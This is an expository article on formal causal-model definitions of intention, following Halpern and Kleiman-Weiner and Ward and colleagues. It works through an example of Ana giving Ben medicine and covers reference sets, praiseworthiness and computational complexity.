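# Judging whether one agent intends another's benefit: definitions of intention in causal models and causal games

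## Intending to help, and the causal models used to define it

On a widespread view, an agent intends an outcome when that outcome is its reason for acting. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have expressed this view mathematically. They specify what the agent believes about causes and effects and how much it values each possible result, then work out how its options would compare if the outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some other action would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was a reason for the action it chose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, wanted such a definition to help judge moral responsibility. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, wanted one that applies to machine-learning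 systems. Many researchers avoid mentioning the intentions of these systems because the word "intention" has no agreed meaning in machine learning.

Helping is an awkward case for these definitions because it involves a second point of view. The intention in question is the helper's, but the recipient may have his own opinion of what is good for him.

Ben is ill in bed. Ana gives him a dose of medicine, and the next morning he is well. We can ask whether she helped him, whether she meant to help him, and whether she meant to give him medicine at all, and answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the illness was going to pass overnight anyway, the dose made no difference to his recovery, however kindly Ana meant it. A well-meant dose can also make a patient worse. If Ana gave Ben the medicine only because his mother was standing in the doorway, he may owe his recovery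 to Ana even though his recovery was not her aim. She may also have knocked the bottle into his tea by accident in the dark, and the medicine could still have cured him.

### Which kind of intention

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces its subject under three headings: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. For example, Ana can intend to visit Ben next week, give him medicine intentionally rather than spill it, and give it with the intention of curing him. The formal definitions concern the third, the "intention with which" someone acts, and Ward and colleagues say explicitly that they aim to capture only that.

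The restriction excludes some intentions and some intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. This person has not acted on the intention, so a test that starts from a chosen action cannot be applied. The same entry describes a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house, and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, yet he neither intends nor wants their deaths. Similarly, if a helper foresees a bad side effect of her help and goes ahead anyway, the definitions do not count the side effect as something she intends.

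According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson's early account explained the intention with which someone acts by a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and the belief that this action is of that kind. The causal definitions can be read as a mathematical version of this account, with a utility function in place of the attitude and a causal model in place of the belief.

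An older tradition in artificial intelligence used logic to describe intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined it in terms of beliefs and goals. On their definition, an agent intends something if it has that thing as a goal and is committed to it, giving it up only under certain conditions, such as coming to believe that it has already achieved it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention equal status with belief and desire, as a primitive that the logic does not define in terms of anything else. Some current work does much the same. In *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), each model includes a set of possible worlds in which the agent's intention is satisfied. Such a logic can be used to derive what follows if Ana intends Ben's recovery, but whether she intends it must already be specified,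 and this is what we need to find out when judging helpers.

This complaint doesn't apply to Cohen and Levesque's logic, which does define intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead object that it doesn't represent an agent's utilities and can't express counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and cites a standard textbook on multiagent systems that calls the attempt "the road to hell".

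### Causal models, settings and interventions

A causal model describes a situation by variables and by equations that show how each variable depends on others. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's notation it is a pair

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F}),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ lists the variables with their possible values and $\mathcal{F}$ contains one equation for every variable that the model explains. Other variables, the background variables, take their values from factors outside the model.

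Strip the sickroom story down to a single decision. Ana can give Ben the medicine ($G = 1$) or wait ($G = 0$). Ben recovers ($R = 1$) or does not ($R = 0$). One background variable, $T$, stands for the type of patient Ben is. With two possible actions and two possible results there are exactly four ways in which his recovery could depend on the medicine, hence four types:

$$R = \begin{cases} G & \text{if the medicine cures him,} \\ 1 & \text{if he recovers anyway,} \\ 0 & \text{if he fails to recover anyway,} \\ 1 - G & \text{if the medicine harms him.} \end{cases}$$

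The medicine harms patients who recover only without it. For now, $R$ is also the benefit variable, which represents how well things go for the recipient.

A setting is one full assignment of values to the background variables, which here is a type, $T = t$. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this a "context" and use "causal setting" for a model together with a context.) The equations must not be circular, so that once we know the setting and Ana's action, we can solve them in order and get a single value for every other variable. All the uncertainty is about the setting, since Ben's type determines whether the medicine works.

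An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides its equation. The notation is

$$M_{X \leftarrow x},$$

which denotes the model $M$ with the equation for $X$ struck out and $X = x$ put in its place, all other equations untouched. With a setting $t$ in hand, $R_{G \leftarrow g}(t)$ is the value that $R$ takes when one sets $G$ to $g$. For a patient of the harmed type, $R_{G \leftarrow 1}(t) = 0$ and $R_{G \leftarrow 0}(t) = 1$.

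The definitions of intention depend on the difference between setting a variable and observing it. Ana does not know Ben's type. She gives probability 0.6 to his being cured by the medicine, 0.3 to his recovering with or without it, 0.1 to his not recovering either way, and 0 to his being harmed by it. Suppose she gives the dose and then sees that he is well. She can now rule out the type that doesn't recover either way, and the probability that the medicine cured him rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Now suppose instead that someone sets $R$ to 1 from outside, with a treatment that works on everybody. Ben's recovery then carries no information about his type, so the probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Asking whether Ana would still give the medicine if Ben's recovery were assured means asking about setting $R$, as in this second case.

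### Expected utility and epistemic states

Ana values Ben's recovery at 10, and the effort of giving the medicine costs her 1, so her utility is $u = 10R - G$. Her expected utility from an action $g$ is

$$EU(g) = \sum_{t} \Pr(t)\, u\big(g,\, R_{G \leftarrow g}(t)\big).$$

Her expected utility from doing $g$ is the utility of what would happen if she did $g$, averaged over the types Ben might be and weighted by their probabilities. If she gives the medicine, he recovers with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so her expected utility is 9 − 1 = 8. If she waits, he recovers with probability 0.3, so her expected utility is 3.

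This is enough to settle whether she intended to act at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended when the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. Giving counts as intended, since its expected utility is 8 and the alternative's is 3. The requirement of an alternative excludes accidents. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no other option at that moment, so he did not intend to let go, even if he would have done so on purpose with steadier nerves. The result depends on which options are listed. A man who obeys at gunpoint intends what he does if refusing and dying is listed as an option, but not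 if it is left out.

Probabilities and utilities together make up an agent's epistemic state, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write as

$$\mathcal{E} = (\Pr, \mathcal{K}, \mathbf{u}).$$

$\mathcal{K}$ is a set of causal models, each paired with a setting. $\Pr$ gives the probability that the agent assigned to each pair before acting, and $\mathbf{u}$ gives the utility of each complete way things could turn out. An agent can therefore be unsure both how the world works and which background facts hold. This distinction doesn't matter in the medicine example, where one could replace the single model with four types by four models, one for each type, without changing any of the numbers. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an economics paper, uses a similar format. Its decision-maker also holds probabilistic beliefs about which causal model is true and gets utility from the values of variables,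 and she revises her beliefs each period as she intervenes and observes the results.

Two people can have different epistemic states. For example, Ben agrees with Ana about which types of patient there are but disagrees with her about which type he is.

| Ben's type | Recovers if Ana gives | Recovers if Ana waits | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured by the medicine | yes | no | 0.6 | 0 |
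| Recovers anyway | yes | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fails to recover anyway | no | no | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Harmed by the medicine | no | yes | 0 | 0.4 |

Ben expects to recover with probability 0.2 if Ana gives him the medicine, and with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if she waits. Somebody with Ana's utilities and Ben's probabilities would expect a utility of 2 − 1 = 1 from giving the medicine and 6 from waiting, and so would wait. A difference in beliefs is therefore enough to produce the disagreement over the medicine, without any difference in goodwill.

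### Influence models and causal games

Ward and colleagues work with a variant that builds the decision and the utility into the model itself. They call it a structural causal influence model, or influence model for short:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{G}, F, P).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, free of cycles. Its variables come in three sorts: chance variables such as Ben's recovery, decision variables such as Ana's choice, and utility variables, whose values are the payoffs. $F$ has an equation for every variable except the decision, and $P$ is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another. The agent supplies the missing equation by choosing a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action to whatever the agent can observe when it decides. With a policy in place the influence model becomes an ordinary causal model.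 The agent's task is to choose the policy with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\Big],$$

the expected sum of its utility variables when it follows $\pi$.

Ana observes nothing about Ben's type, so her only policies are "give" and "wait". If she had a test that revealed his type, there would be an arrow from his type to her decision, and she would have sixteen policies, one for each way of assigning an action to each of the four types. Under the best policy, she gives the medicine only when it would cure Ben. He still recovers with probability 0.9, but she avoids the effort of giving the medicine with probability 0.4, so her expected utility rises from 8 to 8.4.

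Ward and colleagues distinguish two uses of an influence model. It can be the agent's subjective model, which the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. This is the usual reading for questions of intention, since what an agent intends depends on what it believes. It can also represent the world as it is, which is more convenient for an observer who wants to infer intentions from behaviour. Somebody still has to draw that graph and fill in the probabilities, so it is safer to call the result the modeller's model. Ana's and Ben's columns in the table give two different influence models of the medicine, and a third party with a pharmacology textbook might write down another.

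With several decision-makers the influence model becomes a causal game. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out the general theory, in which a plain causal model is the case with no agents and an influence model the case with one. Each agent $i$ has its own decisions and its own utility variables $\mathbf{U}^i$, and its expected utility is

$$\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}^i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U], \qquad \pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n).$$

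The formula looks the same as before, except that $\pi$ now includes every agent's policy. What an agent can expect depends on what the others do. If Ben can refuse the dose, his recovery depends on his decision as well as Ana's, and whether fetching the bottle is worthwhile for Ana depends on whether he will take the medicine.

An analysis using causal games must also specify when agents learn of an intervention. Suppose a hospital guarantees that Ben recovers whatever Ana does. If Ana learns this before she decides, she waits, because waiting brings her 10 and giving only 9. If the hospital intervenes unannounced after she has decided to give, she still gives. Hammond and colleagues call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. Tests of intention based on changes in behaviour need pre-policy interventions, because an agent who doesn't know that the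 outcome is guaranteed has no reason to change what she does.

Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents in a causal game know its parameters, including the probabilities. Economists call this a common prior. The paper notes that the assumption can be relaxed, but leaves aside the complications this would introduce. In the medicine case, Ana and Ben do not have a common prior, because she thinks the medicine cannot harm him and he thinks it cannot cure him. No single standard causal game can represent both their beliefs, so anyone who writes one down has to decide whose probabilities to use.

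### Actual causation, and what Ben thinks Ana is doing

There remains the question whether Ana helped. It concerns a particular occasion, and the concept for it is actual causation. In the medicine example, giving the dose is an actual cause of Ben's recovery in setting $t$ when

$$G = 1, \quad R = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{G \leftarrow 0}(t) = 0.$$

She gave it, he recovered, and he would not have recovered if she hadn't given it, so the simple but-for condition is met. The full definition of actual causation in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper is more permissive, so that it can handle backup causes. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. The definition captures this by letting one hold other variables at their actual values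 (Billy did not throw) while varying the suspected cause. It also excludes irrelevant details from the cause, so that dropping a lit cigarette counts as the cause of a fire but dropping it while sneezing does not. A theorem of Ward and colleagues, discussed later, connects actual causation with intention, and its proof requires only the but-for condition.

By that condition, giving the medicine causes Ben's recovery only if he is the type of patient it cures. Ana is 90 per cent confident that he will be well after a dose, but only 60 per cent confident that the dose will cause his recovery. The remaining 30 per cent is her probability that he would have recovered without it. On Ben's probabilities, the medicine has no chance of causing his recovery and a 40 per cent chance of preventing it.

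Suppose Ana gives Ben the medicine. She is confident in her own figures, and his recovery is the only thing she stands to gain. Can a formal test show that she intends to benefit Ben, even if she is harming him according to his own model?

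## Running the test on a variable: Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

It can under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions. These use Ana's own probabilities and utilities, so the 40 per cent chance of harm that Ben sees in the medicine does not affect the verdict. To reach that verdict, we establish that she intended to give the medicine, then find out which variables she meant to affect by giving it, and then which values she wanted those variables to take.

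We already know that she intended to give the medicine, because she expected more from giving than from waiting. In symbols, the requirement that no alternative $a'$ be better in expectation than the chosen action $a$ is

$$\sum_{(M,t)\in\mathcal{K}} \Pr(M,t)\,\big(\mathbf{u}(w_{M,A\leftarrow a,t})-\mathbf{u}(w_{M,A\leftarrow a',t})\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

$A$ is the action variable, and the "world" $w_{M,A\leftarrow a,t}$ is the complete list of values that the model's variables take when the agent does $a$ in model $M$ and setting $t$.

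### Two cases that defeat the simple test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the natural idea that an agent intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action been unable to affect it, and they give two cases in which this idea is wrong.

A surgeon believes that the only way to save a patient with lung cancer is to remove part of the lung. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The surgeon would not have operated if doing so could not have affected whether the patient lived. So under the simple test, he intended to affect the variable "whether the patient lives", and that variable took the value death. Yet nobody would say that he intended the death, because he wanted the variable to take its other value. This is why the definition has separate steps for variables and for values.

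In the other case, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, going to jail is worth −200, and he doesn't care what happens to Sibella. The simple test correctly implies that he intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's, because he would not have planted a bomb that couldn't affect Rufus but would have planted one that couldn't affect Sibella. If each death is instead worth 50 to him, he would plant the bomb even if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was. The simple test then implies that he intends neither death, although he planted the bomb to bring about both.

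Kind acts have the same structure. A woman who drives across town with food for two sick friends might well have made the trip for either of them alone. According to the simple test, she does not intend to help either one.

### Intending to affect a variable

The repair is to look at sets of variables. Let $\mathbf{O}$ be the variables in question and let $REF(a)$ be the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare the chosen action $a$. The agent intends to affect $\mathbf{O}$ by doing $a$ if there is a set $\mathbf{O}'$ that contains $\mathbf{O}$ and meets two conditions:

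(a) with the variables in $\mathbf{O}'$ fixed as $a$ would fix them, some alternative is at least as good as $a$,

$$EU(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in REF(a)}\;\sum_{(M,t)\in\mathcal{K}}\Pr(M,t)\,\mathbf{u}\big(w_{M,\,(A\leftarrow a',\;\mathbf{O}'\leftarrow \mathbf{o}'_{A\leftarrow a}),\,t}\big);$$

(b) $\mathbf{O}'$ is minimal, so that no strict subset of it, the empty set included, also meets condition (a).

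The subscript on the right describes a world in which the agent does $a'$, but the variables in $\mathbf{O}'$ take the values $\mathbf{o}'_{A\leftarrow a}$ that they would have had under $a$. If some alternative $a'$ is then just as attractive as $a$, the effects of $a$ on those variables were enough to explain her choice.

The paper gives no probability that Louis goes to jail. Suppose he puts it at one in ten, an expected loss of 20, and is sure the bomb will kill both people at the table. In the version with 50 for each death, planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If we fix only one death, Rufus's or Sibella's, Louis gets 50 by staying at home, so he would still plant the bomb. If we fix both, he gets 100 by staying at home, so the pair meets condition (a) and no smaller set does. Because the definition lets $\mathbf{O}$ be part of a larger set, Louis intends to affect each of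 the two outcomes, whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies.

Condition (b) excludes byproducts. In the version where Louis cares only about Rufus, the pair of deaths still meets condition (a), but so does Rufus's death alone, so Sibella's death is excluded. This depends on checking every subset of $\mathbf{O}'$. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates the condition so that it covers only those subsets that still contain $\mathbf{O}$. On that wording, Louis would intend to affect Sibella's fate even when he doesn't care about it, because the pair meets condition (a), her death alone does not, and Rufus's death alone is never checked.

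### The verdict on Ana

Ana's only alternative is to wait. We fix Ben's recovery, in each setting, at the value it would have if Ana gave him the medicine. Then even if she waits, he recovers if the medicine would cure him or he would recover anyway, and stays ill if neither is true. Waiting is therefore worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, one more than giving, because Ana gets the same recovery without the effort. Condition (a) holds for $\{R\}$ but fails for the empty set, since waiting with nothing fixed is worth only 3. So Ana intends to affect Ben's recovery.

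Fixing the variable this way keeps the medicine's one-in-ten chance of failure, so waiting is worth 9 and giving 8. The values were 10 and 9 in the earlier example, where the hospital guaranteed Ben's recovery.

An older version of the test gives the same result. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) use influence diagrams, graphs like those of influence models, with a node for each variable. They define the "best foreseen outcome" as the one with the highest product of utility and probability under the agent's best policy. For Ana this is recovery after a dose, at 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The intention is then a minimal set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. Removing recovery from Ana's diagram leaves only the effort, so her best policy becomes waiting.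 Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 100 people about trolley dilemmas, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley onto another track. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.97, which is some evidence that a test of this form matches how people ordinarily talk about intention.

Now suppose Ben's mother is in the doorway and Ana wants only her approval, which Ana gets if and only if she gives the medicine. The approval is worth 4 to Ana and the effort still subtracts 1, so giving the medicine is worth 3. Waiting is worth 0 with Ben's recovery fixed and 4 with his mother's approval fixed. Ana therefore intends to affect the approval but not the recovery, even though the medicine helps Ben as much as before.

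Most helpers are somewhere in between. If Ana values the recovery at 10 and the approval at 4, giving is worth 9 + 4 − 1 = 12. Waiting is worth 9 with the recovery fixed, 7 with the approval fixed, and 13 with both fixed, so she intends to affect both. The pattern generalises. Suppose there is one alternative, utility is a sum over outcomes that do not influence one another, the action raises the expected value of outcome $i$ by $g_i$, and it costs $c$ more than the alternative. Then a set $S$ of outcomes meets condition (a) exactly when

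$$\sum_{i\notin S} g_i \;\le\; c,$$

that is, when the gains left outside the set would not be worth the cost. Any outcome with $g_i > c$ has to be in every such set. A helper therefore intends every benefit that would have repaid the cost of helping on its own.

That test is easy to pass when helping requires little sacrifice. If Ben's recovery is worth only 2 to Ana, the medicine's 60 per cent chance of curing him is worth 1.2. Since 1.2 is more than 1, Ana still intends to affect his recovery, even if his mother's approval is worth a thousand to her. A positive verdict shows that the recipient's benefit was among the helper's reasons, but not that it was the main one or that she would go on helping if helping became a little harder.

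### Help that costs nothing, and help by holding back

In these examples helping takes some effort, so the alternative becomes attractive once we fix the benefit. If giving the medicine takes Ana no effort, giving it is worth 9, and so is waiting with the recovery fixed. The definition in the full version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper allows a tie, so Ana intends to affect the recovery. The conference version requires some alternative to be strictly better, so by that definition she doesn't. The full version is the one to use for helping, since help that takes no effort can still be kind. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had avoided such ties by attaching a small penalty to any departure from the default.

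The definition has more difficulty with cases where an agent holds back. A carer with Ana's utilities and Ben's probabilities, for example, thinks the medicine is more likely to hurt Ben than to help him, so she leaves it in the cupboard. Waiting is worth 6 to her, and giving the medicine is worth 1. If Ben's recovery is held fixed at what it would be if she waited, giving the medicine is worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is still less than 6. Condition (a) fails, so the carer apparently does not intend to affect Ben's recovery, although she is protecting him from what she thinks is a dangerous drug. The condition fails because waiting also saves her effort, which gives her a reason to wait whatever happens to Ben.

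The verdict changes if the model has a separate variable for effort, because we can then fix the recovery and the effort together. Giving and waiting tie at 6, fixing either variable alone is not enough, and so the carer intends to affect both. This seems a better description of her, but it depends on adding a variable that a modeller thinking only of the dose and the recovery might leave out. Under the conference version's wording, adding the variable does not help, because the result is a tie.

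### From the variable to the value

So far we know only that Ana means to affect whether Ben recovers, and a poisoner might mean to do that too. An agent intends to bring about a particular value $\mathbf{O}=\mathbf{o}$ by doing $a$ if she intends to affect $\mathbf{O}$, if she gives some positive probability to $\mathbf{o}$ resulting from $a$, and if no other value that she thinks could result from $a$ is better in expectation:

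$$\sum_{(M,t)\in\mathcal{K}}\Pr(M,t)\,\mathbf{u}(w_{M,\mathbf{O}\leftarrow\mathbf{o},t})\;\ge\;\sum_{(M,t)\in\mathcal{K}}\Pr(M,t)\,\mathbf{u}(w_{M,\mathbf{O}\leftarrow\mathbf{o}^*,t})\quad\text{for every such }\mathbf{o}^*.$$

(The inequality above is as it appears in the conference version of the paper. The full version has the left-hand sum on both sides, an obvious slip.) In words, the intended value is the best one the agent considers possible.

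Ana thinks that Ben may or may not recover after a dose, and his recovery is worth 10 more to her than his continued illness, so she intends his recovery. The surgeon believed that operating could kill or cure the patient and preferred the cure, so he intended the cure. The patient's death doesn't change this, because the definition uses only what the agent believed and wanted before acting. Likewise, Ana's intention would be the same if Ben got worse overnight.

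Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less happy with this step when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of \$5,000,000 satisfies the definition of intending to win it, but we would normally say that he hopes to win it. They would also say that a doctor who operates on a cancer patient with a 30 per cent chance of complete remission hopes for that result. They suggest that for hopes it may make sense to count all the reasonably good results, such as a remission of ten years, along with the best one. Ashton calls the demand for the best possible outcome "quite extreme", since an outcome can be good enough without being the best. Ward and colleagues have two further objections to it, which led them to a different definition.

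The demand causes no problem when Ben can only recover or not recover, but it does when the benefit comes in degrees. A physiotherapist may think it barely possible that her patient will run again, and very likely that he will manage the stairs. If running is the best value of "mobility" that she considers possible, then under the definition she intends him to run but doesn't intend him to manage the stairs, even though she works towards that every week.

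Bad side effects of helping need a separate treatment. Suppose the medicine is almost certain to give Ben a day of nausea. Ana doesn't intend the nausea, because fixing it gives her no reason to wait. Ashton, who is concerned with criminal law, adds a category of oblique intent for such cases. An agent who intends some outcome also obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above a threshold $C$, given either her action or that the intended outcome comes about. The second alternative covers a plane owner who plants a bomb on board for the insurance money, even if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the deaths are certain if the scheme succeeds. The condition on the side effect doesn't depend on the agent's utilities, so it applies equally to kind and callous helpers.

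### Compared with what?

Ana had only one alternative, so there was no choice about what to include in the reference set. With more alternatives, we have to specify which ones the set includes, and the verdict can depend on that choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with two people who are helping others.

Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund one of two programmes. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and the overhead of either one lowers his utility by 1. He values each school and each clinic at 1. Programme 1 is worth 8 to him, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so he picks programme 1. The table gives the value of each alternative when we fix certain results at their values under programme 1. A set of results meets condition (a) if fixing it makes either alternative worth 8 or more.

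| Results fixed | Value of programme 2 | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, fixing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch to programme 2. The set with both schools and clinics is therefore not minimal, so he intends to affect the schools but not the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this conclusion as wrong, since Daniel cares about clinics as much as schools and is paying for four of them. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he would switch to it only if both the schools and the clinics were fixed, so he intends to affect both.

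The result they reject is a reasonable answer to the question of why Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2. He can only mention the schools, because programme 2 would have supported more clinics. If someone asks why he gave any money at all, he will mention both the schools and the clinics. This second question is usually the one we care about when deciding whether a person means to help, but the test doesn't answer it when the reference set includes both programme 2 and giving nothing, because the comparison with programme 2 then determines the result.

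The rescuer is less admirable. He can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing, and saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He assigns a utility of 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruined shoes, and −1 to the effort of any rescue. Saving Tom and Jim therefore has a total utility of 8.5 and saving George has 9, so he saves George.

If the only alternative is doing nothing, the rescuer intends to save George, because doing nothing is worth 10 once we fix George's survival. He has no intention about his shoes, because they would have stayed clean if he had done nothing. If we add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set, he still intends to save George, but he also intends to keep his shoes from being ruined. This is because, with the shoes fixed in the state in which saving George leaves them, saving Tom and Jim is worth 20 − 1 = 19, which is more than 9.

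The man intended to save George under either reference set. But anyone judging the rescuer would want to know about the shoes, and they don't show up in a comparison with doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that the reference set should sometimes include what society regards as the moral choice as well as the default.

In both of these cases, the verdict that the agent intends to help somebody survives the change of reference set, but in other cases it doesn't. Suppose Ana has a third option, which is to walk to a distant pharmacy for the same medicine and see a friend on the way. The walk lowers her utility by 4, and seeing the friend is worth 6. Giving Ben the medicine from the cupboard is still worth 8 and waiting 3, while the walk is worth 9 + 6 − 4 = 11, so she walks. Compared with waiting alone, she intends to affect both Ben's recovery and the meeting with her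 friend, because waiting is worth 9 with either one fixed and 15 with both. If the reference set also includes taking the medicine from the cupboard, that option is worth 8 + 6 = 14 with the meeting fixed, so the meeting is enough to explain the walk. The recovery alone isn't enough, and the two together aren't minimal. On this comparison, Ana doesn't intend to affect Ben's recovery, even though she is walking to fetch his medicine.

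Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same effect with a choice between two jobs that pay the same. Compared with not working, a man takes the first job for the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the second job, which would please his parents, he takes the first only to impress his girlfriend, because he would earn the same money either way. An outcome that every alternative in the reference set would provide equally is not part of the intention. If every option helps the recipient equally, the helper cannot count as intending the help.

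Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a natural default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects, is often a good choice for the reference set, because people often compare their actions with it. A small reference set also saves computation. If the default is itself the action being judged, as it may be for the carer who leaves the medicine in the cupboard, the comparison has to be with another action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also recommend including actions that are appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the cheapest and the socially best, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model. A judge of helpers therefore has to specify the comparison, such as "rather than doing nothing", before anyone can check the claim that "Ana intends Ben's recovery".

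### When help deserves praise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require intention for praise but not for blame. An action's degree of praiseworthiness for a good outcome is zero unless the agent intended that outcome. Its degree of blameworthiness for a bad outcome depends on how much it raised the probability of that outcome and on how much the agent would have had to give up to do better, and an agent can be to blame for something she did not intend.

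If she did intend it, the starting point is the difference that the action made to its probability, compared with a default action $a_0$:

$$\delta=\max\big(0,\;\Pr([A\leftarrow a]\varphi)-\Pr([A\leftarrow a_0]\varphi)\big),$$

where $[A\leftarrow a]\varphi$ means that the outcome $\varphi$ would result from doing $a$. The comparison is with the default because there is always something worse that one could have done. Bob could have shot Tom and did not, but we do not praise Bob for Tom's survival. With "doing nothing" as the default, $\delta$ is zero and Bob gets no credit.

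Cost raises the degree from there. We admire a rescue more if the rescuer risked his life. But if someone went to great expense mainly for some other purpose, and there was a cheaper way of doing the recipient as much good, the extra expense should earn no extra praise. Let $c^*$ be the cost of the cheapest action that is at least as effective as $a$, and let $N$ be a number large enough to keep the fraction below 1. A formula that behaves as the paper describes is

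$$\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{\max(0,\;c^*-c(a_0))}{N}.$$

The formula printed in the paper has an additional term in the numerator, which would make the degree 1 or more for any help at least as costly as the default. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cannot have meant this, since they introduce the formula to stop the degree from exceeding 1. They add that other functions that rise towards 1 with the cost would also work.

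When Ana takes the medicine from the cupboard, she raises the probability of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9, so $\delta$ is 0.6. With $N = 10$, her degree of praiseworthiness is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If she gives the dose only to please Ben's mother, the degree is zero. If she walks to the pharmacy instead, it is 0.64 again, because using the cupboard would have been easier and just as effective. This assumes that the reference set in the definition of intention contains only waiting. If it also contains using the cupboard, she no longer intends the recovery, and her degree of praiseworthiness falls to zero.

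The number also depends on whose probabilities go into it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), a later paper that restates the definition of blame, points out that it takes an epistemic state as input regardless of whose it is, and $\delta$ works the same way for praise. On Ben's probabilities, the medicine lowers his chance of recovery from 0.6 to 0.2. Then $\delta$ is zero, waiting is at least as effective and has zero cost, and Ana's praise is zero however good her intentions are.

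### How hard the test is to run

We could check Ana by hand because her model has one outcome and four types of patient. In a larger model, deciding whether an action was intended is still easy, because the time it takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the number of settings the agent considers possible. Deciding whether she intended an outcome is harder, because the superset and minimality conditions together require that there exist a set $\mathbf{O}'$ that passes while all of its strict subsets fail. Problems with this "there exists, for all" form belong to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which computer scientists generally believe contains harder problems than the better-known class NP. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause is among the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the same is true of deciding whether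 an agent intended to bring about an outcome.

They don't expect this to matter much in practice, because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. If no set $\mathbf{O}'$ needs more than some fixed number $k$ of variables, the problem becomes polynomial in the number of variables and actions, with degree $k$. A model with 30 variables has about a billion sets of variables, but only 465 with one or two members, which a computer can check quickly. The number of settings can still be large. If the helper is unsure about twenty independent yes-or-no facts, she has about a million settings to average over, even if she cares only about the recipient's recovery.

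## Running the test on an outcome: Ward and colleagues' definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge Ana's intention in two steps. They first show that she means to affect whether Ben recovers, then identify recovery as the best value this variable could take. Ward and colleagues need only one step because they fix particular outcomes instead of whole variables. Their verdict also depends on the setting, so Ana may intentionally cause Ben's recovery if he is the type of patient the medicine cures, but not if he would have recovered anyway.

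### Three informal versions

In the first version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with her action if another action would have been just as good for her, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

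The same comparison works for the surgeon whose patient dies, without a separate step for values. The surgeon did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery doesn't make withholding it any more attractive. If the patient survives, the surgeon did intend that, because withholding surgery becomes attractive when he is guaranteed to survive without it.

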